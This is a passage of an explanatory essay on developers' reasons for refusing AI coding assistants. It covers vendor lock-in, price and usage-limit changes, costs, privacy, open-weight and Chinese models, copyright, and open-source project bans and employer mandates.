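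Other developers dislike the reviewing that replaces writing code. The developer who forgot Pascal loves to write code and hates reviewing other people's, and an agent replaces much of the writing with reviewing. Pride is another reason. The developer writes, "I want to be the artist," and compares generated code to a painting that someone else made on commission.

Many users have the opposite experience. One Anthropic engineer had expected to feel bored or scared but was excited to get more done, and concluded that their enjoyment had always come from the results. On average, Anthropic's staff said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. Another employee, however, who had programmed for 25 years, called the change the end of an era, because feeling competent at coding was a core part of their job satisfaction. The staff answered under their own names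 and their employer sells the tool, so they may have played down their regrets.

The two groups want different things from the same work, so these accounts give no reason to think either is mistaken. No one knows how many developers feel each way.

Enjoyment is a stronger reason for how people code in their own time than for what an employer should pay for. In *I'm no longer using coding assistants on personal projects* (2026), a developer who has used Claude Code extensively now types every line of their own projects because the effort is the point of doing them. They still use Claude Code to look things up and track down errors. For paid work, they follow each client's preference, whether that is a ban on AI or having Claude Code write everything.

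## Dependence on the companies that supply the models

Some developers refuse AI coding assistants because they don't want their work to depend on a company to keep running the model. That company can also change the price, the limits or the terms. By contrast, the editors and compilers developers use to write code themselves are often free and keep working even if their makers go out of business.

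### How lock-in builds up

Vendor lock-in is a state in which leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer must accept its prices and terms. With coding assistants, it can develop in four steps:

1. A team finishes work faster with an agent, so its manager promises customers more features or leaves a vacant post unfilled.
2. The team fits its work to one product. It writes instruction files for the agent, connects it to the issue tracker and the test servers, and learns which requests that agent gets right.
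3. The agent adds code faster than people can get to know it, until the team can no longer maintain the program by hand.
4. The supplier raises the price, lowers the usage limit, replaces the model with one that follows the team's instructions differently, or ends the service.

A program can quickly grow too large for its team to maintain by hand. Suppose five developers can maintain 250,000 lines of code by hand, and their program has 200,000. If they add 20,000 lines a year, they reach the limit after two and a half years. If agents help them add 60,000 a year, they reach it after ten months. From then on they need an agent, even if none of them has lost any skill.

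These steps make the team dependent on one supplier through the team's instructions, integrations and habits. Changing suppliers would end that dependence, but the team would still depend on AI assistance because of its deadlines and the size of its program.

The difference also affects how much a supplier can charge. Suppose a company has 50 developers who each cost it $600 a day, and it pays $3,000 a year per developer for an agent. If changing agents takes each developer three days, the move costs $90,000, or $900 per developer per year when spread over two years. The supplier can therefore raise its price by almost 30% before switching saves the company money. If every supplier raises its price at once, the only alternative is to work without AI. An agent that saves 10% of working time is worth $13,200 a year per developer, so the company would keep paying until the price had more than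 quadrupled.

Many developers already seem to depend on AI in this second way. Some refused to join METR's late-2025 trial, which allowed any brand of AI tool, because they would have had to do half their work without AI.

### Losing access to a model

In August 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought the code editor Cursor for $60 billion. Cursor gives its customers access to models from several makers, including OpenAI. On 28 August OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end its contract with Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the shutoff date and ruled out supplying its next model, Astra. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because other companies owned by Musk had broken them. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

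Cursor's customers had no part in the sale or the dispute, and they got about two and a half months' notice. European law offers them little help. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the EU's rules on switching between cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

The damage was limited, though, because Cursor still offered other models, including Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI business in July. Developers could also enter a personal API key, a code that bills their use of a model directly to their own account with its maker. Popular AI (2026) warns in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that a personal key doesn't restore several of Cursor's most convenient features, which need model access through Cursor itself.

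Governments can also interrupt access, as the US export control directive did with Fable 5 in June. Hua's study of that suspension found no clear effect on merged pull requests, which suggests that losing the best model does little harm when a nearly equal one is available. But Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so developers had not yet built their workflows around it.

Companies also withdraw products in the ordinary course of business. On 18 June 2026, after 30 days' notice, Google stopped offering its coding agent Gemini CLI to subscribers of its AI plans and to free users of Gemini Code Assist, and moved them to a successor. Customers with a paid API key could keep using it.

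### Changes to prices and limits

Most changes are less dramatic. oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴* (2026), a Japanese log of price and usage limit changes, lists 27 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cursor since 2025, each linked to the company's own notice. The table shows some of its entries from the second half of 2026 and two others that caused complaints. Prices are per million input tokens and per million output tokens.

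| Date in 2026 | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Anthropic | Kept Claude Sonnet 5 at its introductory $2 and $10, cancelling a rise to $3 and $15 |
| 14 September | Anthropic | Set weekly Claude Code limits 25% above the standard level and 17% below the temporary one |
| 29 September | OpenAI | Announced a cut in the usage included in its $200-a-month plan |
| 29 October | OpenAI | Cancelled that cut and doubled the usage included in its $100 and $500 plans |
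| November | OpenAI | Corrected its counting, so that Codex users reach their limits sooner |
| 1 December (scheduled) | Google | Doubled the price of two Gemini 4 models, from $2 and $10 to $4 and $20 |

Several of these changes favoured the customer, and two companies withdrew increases or cuts they had announced, as one would expect when suppliers compete. But terms that change every few weeks make it hard for a team to set next year's budget.

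In September, Anthropic set weekly limits that were higher than its old standard but lower than the temporary limits they replaced. paddo (2026), in *The Raise That Is a Cut*, explains that Anthropic had raised the limits by 50% in May as a temporary measure, then extended the increase repeatedly, for four months in all. If the old standard was 100, users had 150 all summer and 125 from September. Anthropic gave both percentages in its announcement, but a developer who had started in June had only ever had the limit of 150 and had planned their work around it.

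OpenAI's correction in November was harder to plan for. The company emailed Codex users that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests to its newest models. Gupta (2026) complains in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that the email gave no figures, so customers could not work out how much less they would get for the same money.

### What the tools cost

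Anthropic publicly estimates that Claude Code costs large companies about $13 a day per programmer, up from an earlier estimate of about $6 (Rojas, 2026, *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*). The rise came from heavier use. Anthropic charges these customers by the token, and Claude Code resends whole files and the earlier conversation to the model with each exchange, so longer sessions and more automated work cost more even when the price per token stays the same.

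At $13 a day, the tool costs $2,860 over a year of 220 working days. For a developer who costs $132,000 a year, it pays for itself if it saves a little over 2% of their time. At that price, cost is a weak reason to refuse it.

The growth is more worrying. Four more doublings would bring the bill to $208 a day, or almost $46,000 a year. OpenAI's researchers went well past that within months. The investor Tunguz notes that the median researcher there used $14 of AI a day in late March 2026, about what a programmer at a large company uses now. That rose to more than $600 by mid-August (Fortune, 2026) and, according to figures OpenAI published in November, to $2,400 in October, about 170 times the March amount. These are list prices, so a customer who worked the same way would get that bill.

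Epoch AI found that the price per token for the same level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Bills can still rise because developers move to newer models and use far more tokens. Token use also depends on the tool. In one comparison on the same tasks, Claude Code used about three times as many tokens as Codex, according to Huxiu's *AI编程工具竞争加剧* (2026).

#### Prices below cost

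A buyer may also pay less than the service costs to run. Suppose a developer pays $200 a month for a subscription and uses computing that costs the supplier $350. Investors cover the $150 difference as long as the supplier puts winning customers ahead of profit. Later the supplier has to raise the price, lower the limits or find a cheaper way to run the model.

A company that buys coding agents risks making decisions based on a low price that later rises. For example, it might leave a developer's post vacant because the remaining developers can do the work with agents that cost $200 a month per person. If the price then rises to $400, the company might regret that decision, but reversing it would be slow because hiring takes months and the new developer would have to learn a program that agents wrote.

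Customers usually can't tell whether they are in this position, because suppliers don't publish what a typical subscriber costs them. Falling computing costs may also spare the buyer a price rise. If the computing in the example becomes half as expensive within a year, $200 will cover it, as long as the developer doesn't use the saving to run twice as many agents.

### Private code on other companies' servers

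An assistant whose model runs on a supplier's servers has to send text to those servers. Autocomplete sends mostly the code around the cursor. An agent sends every file it opens and the output of every command it runs, which can include passwords in a settings file or customer records in test data. The supplier may store the text for a time or, under some terms, use it to train models. Someone who breaks into the supplier's systems might read it. If the developer uses an editor such as Cursor with another company's model, the code passes through two companies.

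Users reply that most teams already keep their code on someone else's servers, often GitHub's, so an assistant adds one more company with access to it. That is a good argument for an ordinary web shop, but not for a company that keeps its code in-house. It also doesn't cover the passwords and command output that an assistant may send, which nobody would upload to GitHub on purpose.

Few people seem to refuse mainly because of privacy, which was one of the rarer reasons in O'Brien and colleagues' survey of scientists. But it can prevent companies that have promised their customers confidentiality from using the best tools, as it did at the robotics company AKE. Some companies can solve the problem by paying more. Since February 2026, Anthropic has offered to process requests only in the United States for 10% more on its newer models, though it still receives the text.

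### Changing to another supplier

The strongest reply to the worry about lock-in is that the code stays portable. A program written with Claude Code is ordinary text, so a developer can open the same folder with Codex. The instruction files are text too, although Codex may follow them less well.

Developers do switch tools. In JetBrains' surveys, Copilot lost users while Claude Code and Codex grew. Huxiu describes data on 100 heavy users of coding tools, of whom 96 used Claude Code and 56% used nothing else. This doesn't quite fit the article's remark that most heavy users combine several tools, but about four in ten had a second one available. Usage limits were the main reason people moved to Codex.

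Price rises have the same effect on companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* that some business customers moved to Claude Code after Cursor raised its prices. Others used open-source harnesses, which are free versions of the software that surrounds a model and carries out its commands, and cut their bills by up to 97%. A saving that large is the best case and probably also involves a much cheaper model.

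A company switches suppliers more slowly than an individual because it may have to repeat the security checks, legal approval and pilots that determined the pace of adoption in Chen and Stratton's study. A company that has approved two suppliers in advance avoids most of this delay but duplicates some work.

None of this reduces dependence on AI itself. If every strong supplier became expensive, or a new law restricted them all, a team whose program had grown beyond what it could maintain without AI would have no good alternative.

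### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. Once a company has a copy, the model's maker can't raise its price, lower its usage limits or switch it off, and the company can keep its code on its own machines. The usual objections are that such models are weaker and expensive to run.

#### How far behind they are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in time. For each open-weight model, he looked up its score on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time, and then found the day on which a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the results were as follows:

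| Model | Score | Time since a proprietary model reached that score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the best proprietary model | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot | 337 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 323 | 177 days |

A company that ran Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December had a model roughly as good as the best one on sale at the start of September. Ergo matches Fable 5, the model that the export directive cut off in June. A company can now download a model about as capable as Fable 5, and no directive can remove the downloaded copy.

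Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions model makers can't see. Some open-weight models may therefore do better on well-known tests than in ordinary work. A buyer can check this by trying the model on a few dozen past changes to their own program.

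Whether a lag of three to ten months matters depends on the work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) claims that either kind of model is adequate for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. This claim is generous, because it relies on the task length at which a model fails half the time. But for boilerplate and tests, the models of early autumn 2026 were already good enough. Anyone who found the agents of that time useful has little reason to call an equally good open-weight model useless.

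A downloaded model also falls further behind over time, because it stays the same while others improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best models when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. Staying close to the best models therefore depends on new free releases from companies that may stop making them.

#### What it costs to run one

The best open-weight models are far too large for a laptop. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 gigabytes of memory when stored compactly, at half a byte each. Tunguz notes that Kimi K3, Moonshot's model from July, has 2.8 trillion. It would need 1,400 gigabytes, at least fifty times what a typical laptop has. To run models this large, a company would need a server with several of the most expensive AI chips.

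If such a server costs $500,000 and lasts four years, and electricity, space and part of an engineer's time add $125,000 a year, the total is $250,000 a year.

| Developers sharing the server | Cost per developer per year |
|---|---|
| 10 | $25,000 |
| 50 | $5,000 |
| 100 | $2,500 |

At Claude Code's current price of $2,860 a year per developer, the server would be cheaper only for a company with at least 88 developers, and one server might not keep up with that many people running agents at the same time. If hosted agents cost $100 a day per developer, the server would be cheaper for a company with at least 12. Running a model in-house is poor value for a small team today, but it limits the harm from a later price rise.

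There are two cheaper options. A company can rent an open-weight model from a hosting firm. It then has to send its code to that firm, but if the price goes up, it can switch to another host running the same model. Mozilla estimates that in September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the leading closed one on Artificial Analysis's main index and cost 60% as much. Individual developers can run a much smaller model on a good graphics card. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the best models of this size match leading models within about a year, which would put current ones close to the agents of late 2025. However, small models still invent package names more often than the leading ones do.

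#### The warning about Chinese models

The leading open-weight model is Chinese, and American companies are adopting such models widely. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated this for seven months and published a joint report on 20 November. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, argue that Chinese developers sell at prices American ones struggle to match because the state helps cover their losses, and that the terms are already changing. Some newer licences require big companies to negotiate a separate agreement with the developer, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreigners' use of its best models.

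This is the argument about prices below cost, applied to models that are free to download. It is weaker here in one respect, because a licence on the next model doesn't affect the copy a company already has. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that Airbnb and DoorDash, two of the committees' three examples, had never paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb ran its models on servers in the United States, so it could use them without sending customers' data to China.

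The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. They think the models would be harder to remove, since companies adapt and rename them and build them into other products. The comparison is reasonable for a model inside a product, such as Airbnb's customer-service assistant. A coding assistant is easier to remove, because the code it wrote runs without it.

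The remaining risk is in the code itself. The committees found that these models' security can differ from that of American ones in ways that ordinary tests may miss, and a subtle weakness in generated code would persist after the company changed models. Careful review and security tests reduce that risk for code from any model but don't remove it.

Developers may also be using a Chinese model without having chosen one. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, as Slashdot noted in a summary of the investigation. A company that does choose a Chinese model may have to drop it because of a decision in Washington, even if the model's maker changes nothing. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

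## Objections of principle, project bans and employer mandates

Cheaper or better models would resolve many of the objections discussed so far, but they would not satisfy developers who object to how companies trained the models, what the tools do to other people, or who profits from them. Some volunteer projects have adopted bans based on these objections, while many employers have made AI use part of the job.

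### Not wanting to support the companies

In *Why I don't use generative AI*, an academic who refuses to use language models for code argues that AI companies use their power to do harm, for instance by pushing generated content into search engines and code editors whose users never asked for it. The academic also argues that the companies track how much people use their models, as advertisers track clicks, so any use counts as a sign of demand and increases their power.

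Even if one person's use is too small to matter by itself, the academic also worries about influencing others. Colleagues who talked about using AI had made it seem worth trying, despite any reservations they added, and the academic doesn't want to have the same effect. On this view, even disclosing AI use signals approval of it.

Someone who objects only to the companies has much less reason to refuse an open-weight model run at home, which sends its maker no usage figures. The academic accepts that the argument about power doesn't cover independent open models trained with consent, but would still avoid them because, in the academic's view, reading code means working out what its author intended, and generated code has no author who intended anything.

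### Training on other people's code

Models learned to program largely from public code, and the companies that trained them did not ask the people who wrote it. Much of that code was licensed. A permissive licence typically lets anyone reuse the code if they keep the author's name and the licence text with it. A copyleft licence also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. A model can output code that closely resembles its training data but omits the name and the terms, so the user can't tell which licence applies.

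Users reply that programmers have always learned by reading each other's code without asking. Ptacek adds, in his essay to sceptical friends, that few professions have shown less respect for other people's copyright. That charge is fair against programmers who pirate films, but not against someone who chose a copyleft licence so that companies couldn't take the code without giving anything back.

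The best-known lawsuit over AI coding assistants can't settle whether training on public code is lawful, because the plaintiffs did not claim ordinary copyright infringement. In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, claiming that the companies had broken open-source licences and had violated a 1998 American law by removing authors' names and licence notices. In 2024 the judge dismissed the claim about notices because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code, but let them appeal that ruling. The claim about broken licences survived. The closest rulings on training itself concern books. In June 2025, another federal judge in California found that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

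The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give a person enough control over AI output to count as its author, though copyright can cover what the person adds or rearranges. In *docs/devel*, a proposal to the open-source project QEMU, Bonzini (2026) writes that legal opinion seems to be converging on the view that nobody holds copyright in AI output. Bonzini considers it still an open question whether a model might accidentally reproduce someone else's copyrighted code.

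If nobody owns the generated parts of a codebase, a company that keeps its code secret loses little, but a copyleft project can't require others to share their changes to those parts.

### Jobs and bargaining power

In November 2026, 19 jurors of the Independent Games Festival pledged not to vote for games made with generative AI. *A chatbot helped fix ten lines of an indie game* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that their reasons were jobs, the environment and the use of creators' work without consent. The pledge covers programming because the jurors think it deserves the same treatment as other creative work.

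Chen and Stratton found no detectable effect on jobs, but programmers can lose bargaining power without losing their jobs. If a company needs six months to replace the one programmer who understands its billing system, that programmer can ask for a raise. If an agent lets a newcomer take over within a month, the programmer can't ask for as much.

Ptacek replies that open-source software took jobs too, since companies used to pay good money for databases. Programmers mostly welcomed that, and have also automated plenty of other people's work. In practice, one programmer's refusal doesn't stop an employer from hiring someone who uses AI, so refusal protects bargaining power only if many programmers refuse together, as members of a trade union might.

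### Electricity

Electricity use is one of the ethical concerns behind the ban in Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system that volunteers maintain. Critics could answer that Gentoo's users use a good deal of electricity themselves, compiling programs that other systems provide ready-made.

A rough estimate suggests that the electricity a developer's AI agents use depends heavily on how the developer works. If a twentieth of an agent's price pays for electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, Claude Code's typical bill of $13 a day covers 6.5 kilowatt-hours, enough to drive an electric car about 35 kilometres. The median OpenAI researcher's $2,400 a day covers 1,200 kilowatt-hours, about what 40 American homes use in a day. The twentieth is a guess, list prices overstate what OpenAI itself pays, and neither figure includes training. Still, the reply that AI uses no more power than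 an ordinary commute is reasonable for a developer with one agent and much weaker for one who runs many agents all day.

### Bans in open-source projects

Gentoo adopted one of the first bans on AI-generated contributions in April 2024. Michał Górny, who proposed it, cited copyright, quality, and ethical concerns about power consumption and large corporations, according to Tux Machines' *Gentoo Linux tells AI-generated code contributions to fork off* (2024). The policy allows Gentoo to revisit the ban for a tool that raises none of these concerns.

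NetBSD, another free operating system, added a rule to its guidelines a month later (*Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website*, 2024). QEMU, which lets one kind of computer run software made for another, followed in 2025 and explains its ban in *Code provenance*. The programming language project Zig has the strictest rule of the five projects here, in its *Code of Conduct*. Godot, a free game engine, announced its own rule in 2026.

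| Project | What contributors may not submit or do | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Anything created with the help of AI language tools | Packaging AI software, or software that others wrote with AI |
| NetBSD | Generated code, which the guidelines presume to be "tainted" | Generated code with prior written approval from the core team |
| QEMU | Anything believed to include or derive from AI output | AI for research, analysis and debugging, if its output stays out of the contribution |
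| Zig | AI-written code or text, AI editing, translation and bug-finding, and talk about chatbots | Communities outside the project's own spaces set their own rules |
| Godot | Work by autonomous agents and substantial AI-written code | Minor help such as code completion, and machine translation |

Most of these rules have lasted. In February 2026, a participant in a debate at Debian, another Linux project, cited Gentoo's ban in *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026). Zig's rule was still in place in July 2026, and QEMU's documentation still included its ban in late August. In *Will FreeBSD adopt a No-AI policy or such?*, a FreeBSD user describes installing NetBSD in case FreeBSD's policy turns out to be weaker than NetBSD's.

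#### The legal reasons

QEMU requires contributors to sign the Developer's Certificate of Origin, which states that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence. A contributor who copies a function from a colleague can ask where it came from, but can't trace a model's output in the same way, because the model was trained on a mix of code under many licences, some of them incompatible with QEMU's. The project concluded that nobody could honestly sign for such code.

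Gentoo's *Project:Council/AI policy* adds the worry about ownership. Generated material might weaken Gentoo's own copyright claims and void the guarantees of copyleft.

In May 2026, Bonzini proposed relaxing QEMU's ban. Projects that accepted AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble, and his employer, Red Hat, had judged the risk acceptable. But volunteers don't have a company's lawyers to defend them, and even a baseless dispute would distract them for a long time. So he proposed allowing AI only where the project could easily remove the result: tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Using AI for core code would need a maintainer's prior agreement.

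Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected to that last exception. Maydell argued that a maintainer can reasonably accept extra reviewing work, but if the policy aims to limit the damage from copied code, individual maintainers shouldn't be able to waive it. Maydell was also wary of AI-written documentation, because only human readers catch errors in it, while a compiler and tests catch some errors in code. Michael Tsirkin welcomed AI help with documentation because it is very useful to contributors who aren't native English speakers. Zig bans that use and invites people to write in their own language instead.

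#### The burden on volunteers

Open-source projects depend largely on volunteers, whereas a company can pay people to review more code. A stranger with an agent can produce a pull request in minutes that takes an hour to review. Godot had too few qualified reviewers even before AI, and the project says it can no longer ignore the shortage. Its maintainers also found reviewing AI-generated pull requests demoralising. They had accepted tedious reviews because their comments taught newcomers who might become maintainers, and they saw little point in teaching someone who just passed the comments to a model.

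The main reason for Zig's AI ban is the project's investment in new contributors. Loris Cro, who works for the foundation behind the language, compares this investment to poker in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026). Helping a newcomer finish a first pull request often takes longer than making the change oneself, so the project is betting that the person will become a trusted, regular contributor.

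As a made-up example, suppose that helping a newcomer takes 10 hours, and that one newcomer in ten stays and later saves the team 200 hours. The team then saves an average of 20 hours for each newcomer it helps. If newcomers who rely on a model learn less and only one in fifty stays, the average falls to 4 hours. Even if each newcomer's first pull request also saves the team 5 hours, the total is 9 hours, less than the 10 spent helping.

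Cro describes submissions full of hallucinations that didn't compile, first pull requests of 10,000 lines, and contributors who denied using AI but repeated a model's mistakes in the discussion. Cro accepts that this is misuse and that a good contributor could use AI. But Zig receives more pull requests than it can review, so it loses little by choosing to work with other people. A project that struggles to attract contributors would have less reason to copy the rule.

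The ban may keep useful improvements out of Zig. The makers of Bun, Anthropic's tool for running JavaScript, keep their own version of Zig and recently used it to compile Bun four times as fast. Willison (2026) reports that, because of the ban, they didn't plan to offer the improvement to Zig. A Zig contributor replied that the project would not have accepted the change anyway, because it affects the language's design.

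Security reports cause similar trouble. *Zig's Anti-AI Contribution Policy*, a blog post, links to earlier news about curl, a widely used data-transfer program. Curl's maintainers first acted against AI-written bug reports and later ended their bug bounties, the rewards for reporting security flaws. Rewards encourage people to send many doubtful reports, because sending one takes almost no effort, and the maintainers have to check them all. Bonzini mentions a sharp rise in security reports at QEMU too. Better models would produce fewer false reports, but someone would still have to fix the real flaws they find.

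### Disclosure instead of a ban

Other projects accept AI-written code if the contributor discloses it. The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, asks contributors to name the tool in a line beginning "Assisted-by", and a person must take responsibility for the code. Bonzini's proposal for QEMU has a similar line, "AI-used-for", which says whether AI helped with code, tests, documentation or research. It doesn't ask for the model's name because the purpose is to help reviewers decide what to check.

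Debian may have chosen a middle course. *Interim Policy on Use of Generative AI* proposes that F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, temporarily adopt what the proposal calls Debian's new policy. The text is a statement titled "Responsible Use of Generative AI", which was one of the options in a 2026 Debian vote. Debian can change its position later without another such vote.

Disclosure works only if people can be honest without serious consequences. House House, the Australian studio behind *Untitled Goose Game*, described its AI use when it entered its new game, *Big Walk*, in the Independent Games Festival. On 9 November 2026 the 19 jurors published their pledge, which didn't name the game. The next day the studio made its AI use public and put it at well under 0.1% of the game's code, according to *House House Discloses AI Use For 'Under 0.1%' Of Big Walk's Code* (LeBlanc, 2026).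 Negative reviews on the game shop Steam followed.

That small amount included a useful fix. The game ran 50% slower for about 20 seconds at sunrise and sunset, because the graphics software drew shadows for distant objects behind the player. The developers studied the software's code and consulted an engineer at the company that makes it, who concluded that what they wanted was impossible. A chatbot then suggested a fix, which the developers heavily modified into about ten lines that worked.

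This makes the dispute an unusually clear case of an objection that doesn't depend on whether the tools work. The jurors object to how companies trained the models and to what AI does to jobs and the environment, so the pledge covers AI-generated code regardless of its amount or quality. House House partly agreed. In a statement quoted in Demonxz95's *House House Responds to Its AI Controversy Regarding Big Walk*, the studio apologised to people whose standards it had not met. Like the academic, it worried that voluntary disclosure might help make AI seem normal.

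Demonxz95 also writes that the festival disqualified the game, but Popular AI had found no such ruling by 28 November. Kerr (2026), in *Game developers discuss the Big Walk controversy*, points out that the pledge was the jurors' personal choice, not a festival rule. Popular AI notes that a panel of only seven to ten jurors picks the finalists in each category, so a few withheld votes could still matter. A studio watching this would have learned that its competitors might do better by keeping quiet.

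### Employers that require AI

Many employed developers face pressure in the opposite direction. Adaptavist, which sells software and consulting to development teams, published a survey of 1,000 developers in October 2026. They worked in the UK, the US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, according to Woollacott (2026), in *'Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology'*. Sugue (2026), in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, gives the main results:

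| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| AI use is becoming a formal performance measure | 58% |
| Use AI more often than necessary to meet the organisation's expectations | 52% |
| Judged on how much they use AI and not on the quality of their work | 47% |
| Would remove AI agents from the workforce if they could | 41% |
| Worry about losing their job if they don't use AI | 37% |

Sugue's article opens by saying that half of developers use AI mainly to show management that they have adopted it. The 52% figure supports only a weaker claim, because it would also include someone who finds AI useful for most of the day and adds a few pointless requests. Adaptavist has an interest in the result, since it advises companies on how their developers work and recommends that they stop measuring adoption.

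#### Amazon's change of advice

In 2025, as Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, urged staff to work faster with AI, some engineers felt like bystanders in their own jobs, according to TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*. An unofficial leaderboard, Kirorank, later ranked employees by how many tokens they used. Some reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb it, and Amazon shut it down in May 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). "Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible for the sake of the count.

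On 27 October 2026 Amazon published new guidance for its software engineers. Terk Terkowitz, a senior engineer and vice president, wrote that work that doesn't benefit from current AI tools is "a finding, not a failing". Under the guidance, engineers should document the reasons and take them to their manager. Terkowitz called counts of tokens and lines of code deeply flawed measures of productivity and warned against making them targets.

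Amazon still measures AI use, however. Terkowitz wrote that the same measures "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and encouraged managers to compare the tenth of their team that uses AI least with the tenth that uses it most. This correlation is weak evidence that AI helps, because more productive engineers may do more of everything, including prompting. Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, adds that the memo warns people who don't adopt AI that they are falling behind. An engineer who finds that AI doesn't help will probably be in the lowest tenth and may decide it is safer to say nothing.

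#### What mandates do to usage figures

When employers reward use, a high usage figure does not show that developers approve of the tools. JetBrains found that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work every week in mid-2026. If the 41% in Adaptavist's survey who wished they could remove agents from the workforce were representative of the same developers, at least 31% would be using agents every week while wishing they could remove them (90 + 41 − 100 = 31). The true share could be much lower, because the two samples differ and some respondents may have been venting frustration. Surveys that count only non-users would miss all of these people.

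Mandates also make usage a worse measure of how useful AI is. Tokens that Amazon employees spent on meaningless tasks counted as demand for AI, and an outside analyst who compared token use with finished work would have underestimated how productive AI was for people who used it sensibly. Shopify made using AI "a baseline expectation", and its chief executive, Toby Lütke, has since complained of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that make more work for colleagues.

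Developers' choices are better evidence of what they think when no employer is pressuring them. Those who turned down METR's paid trial because they didn't want to work without AI evidently want the tools, as do any engineers who bypass their company's approved assistant to use a better one.
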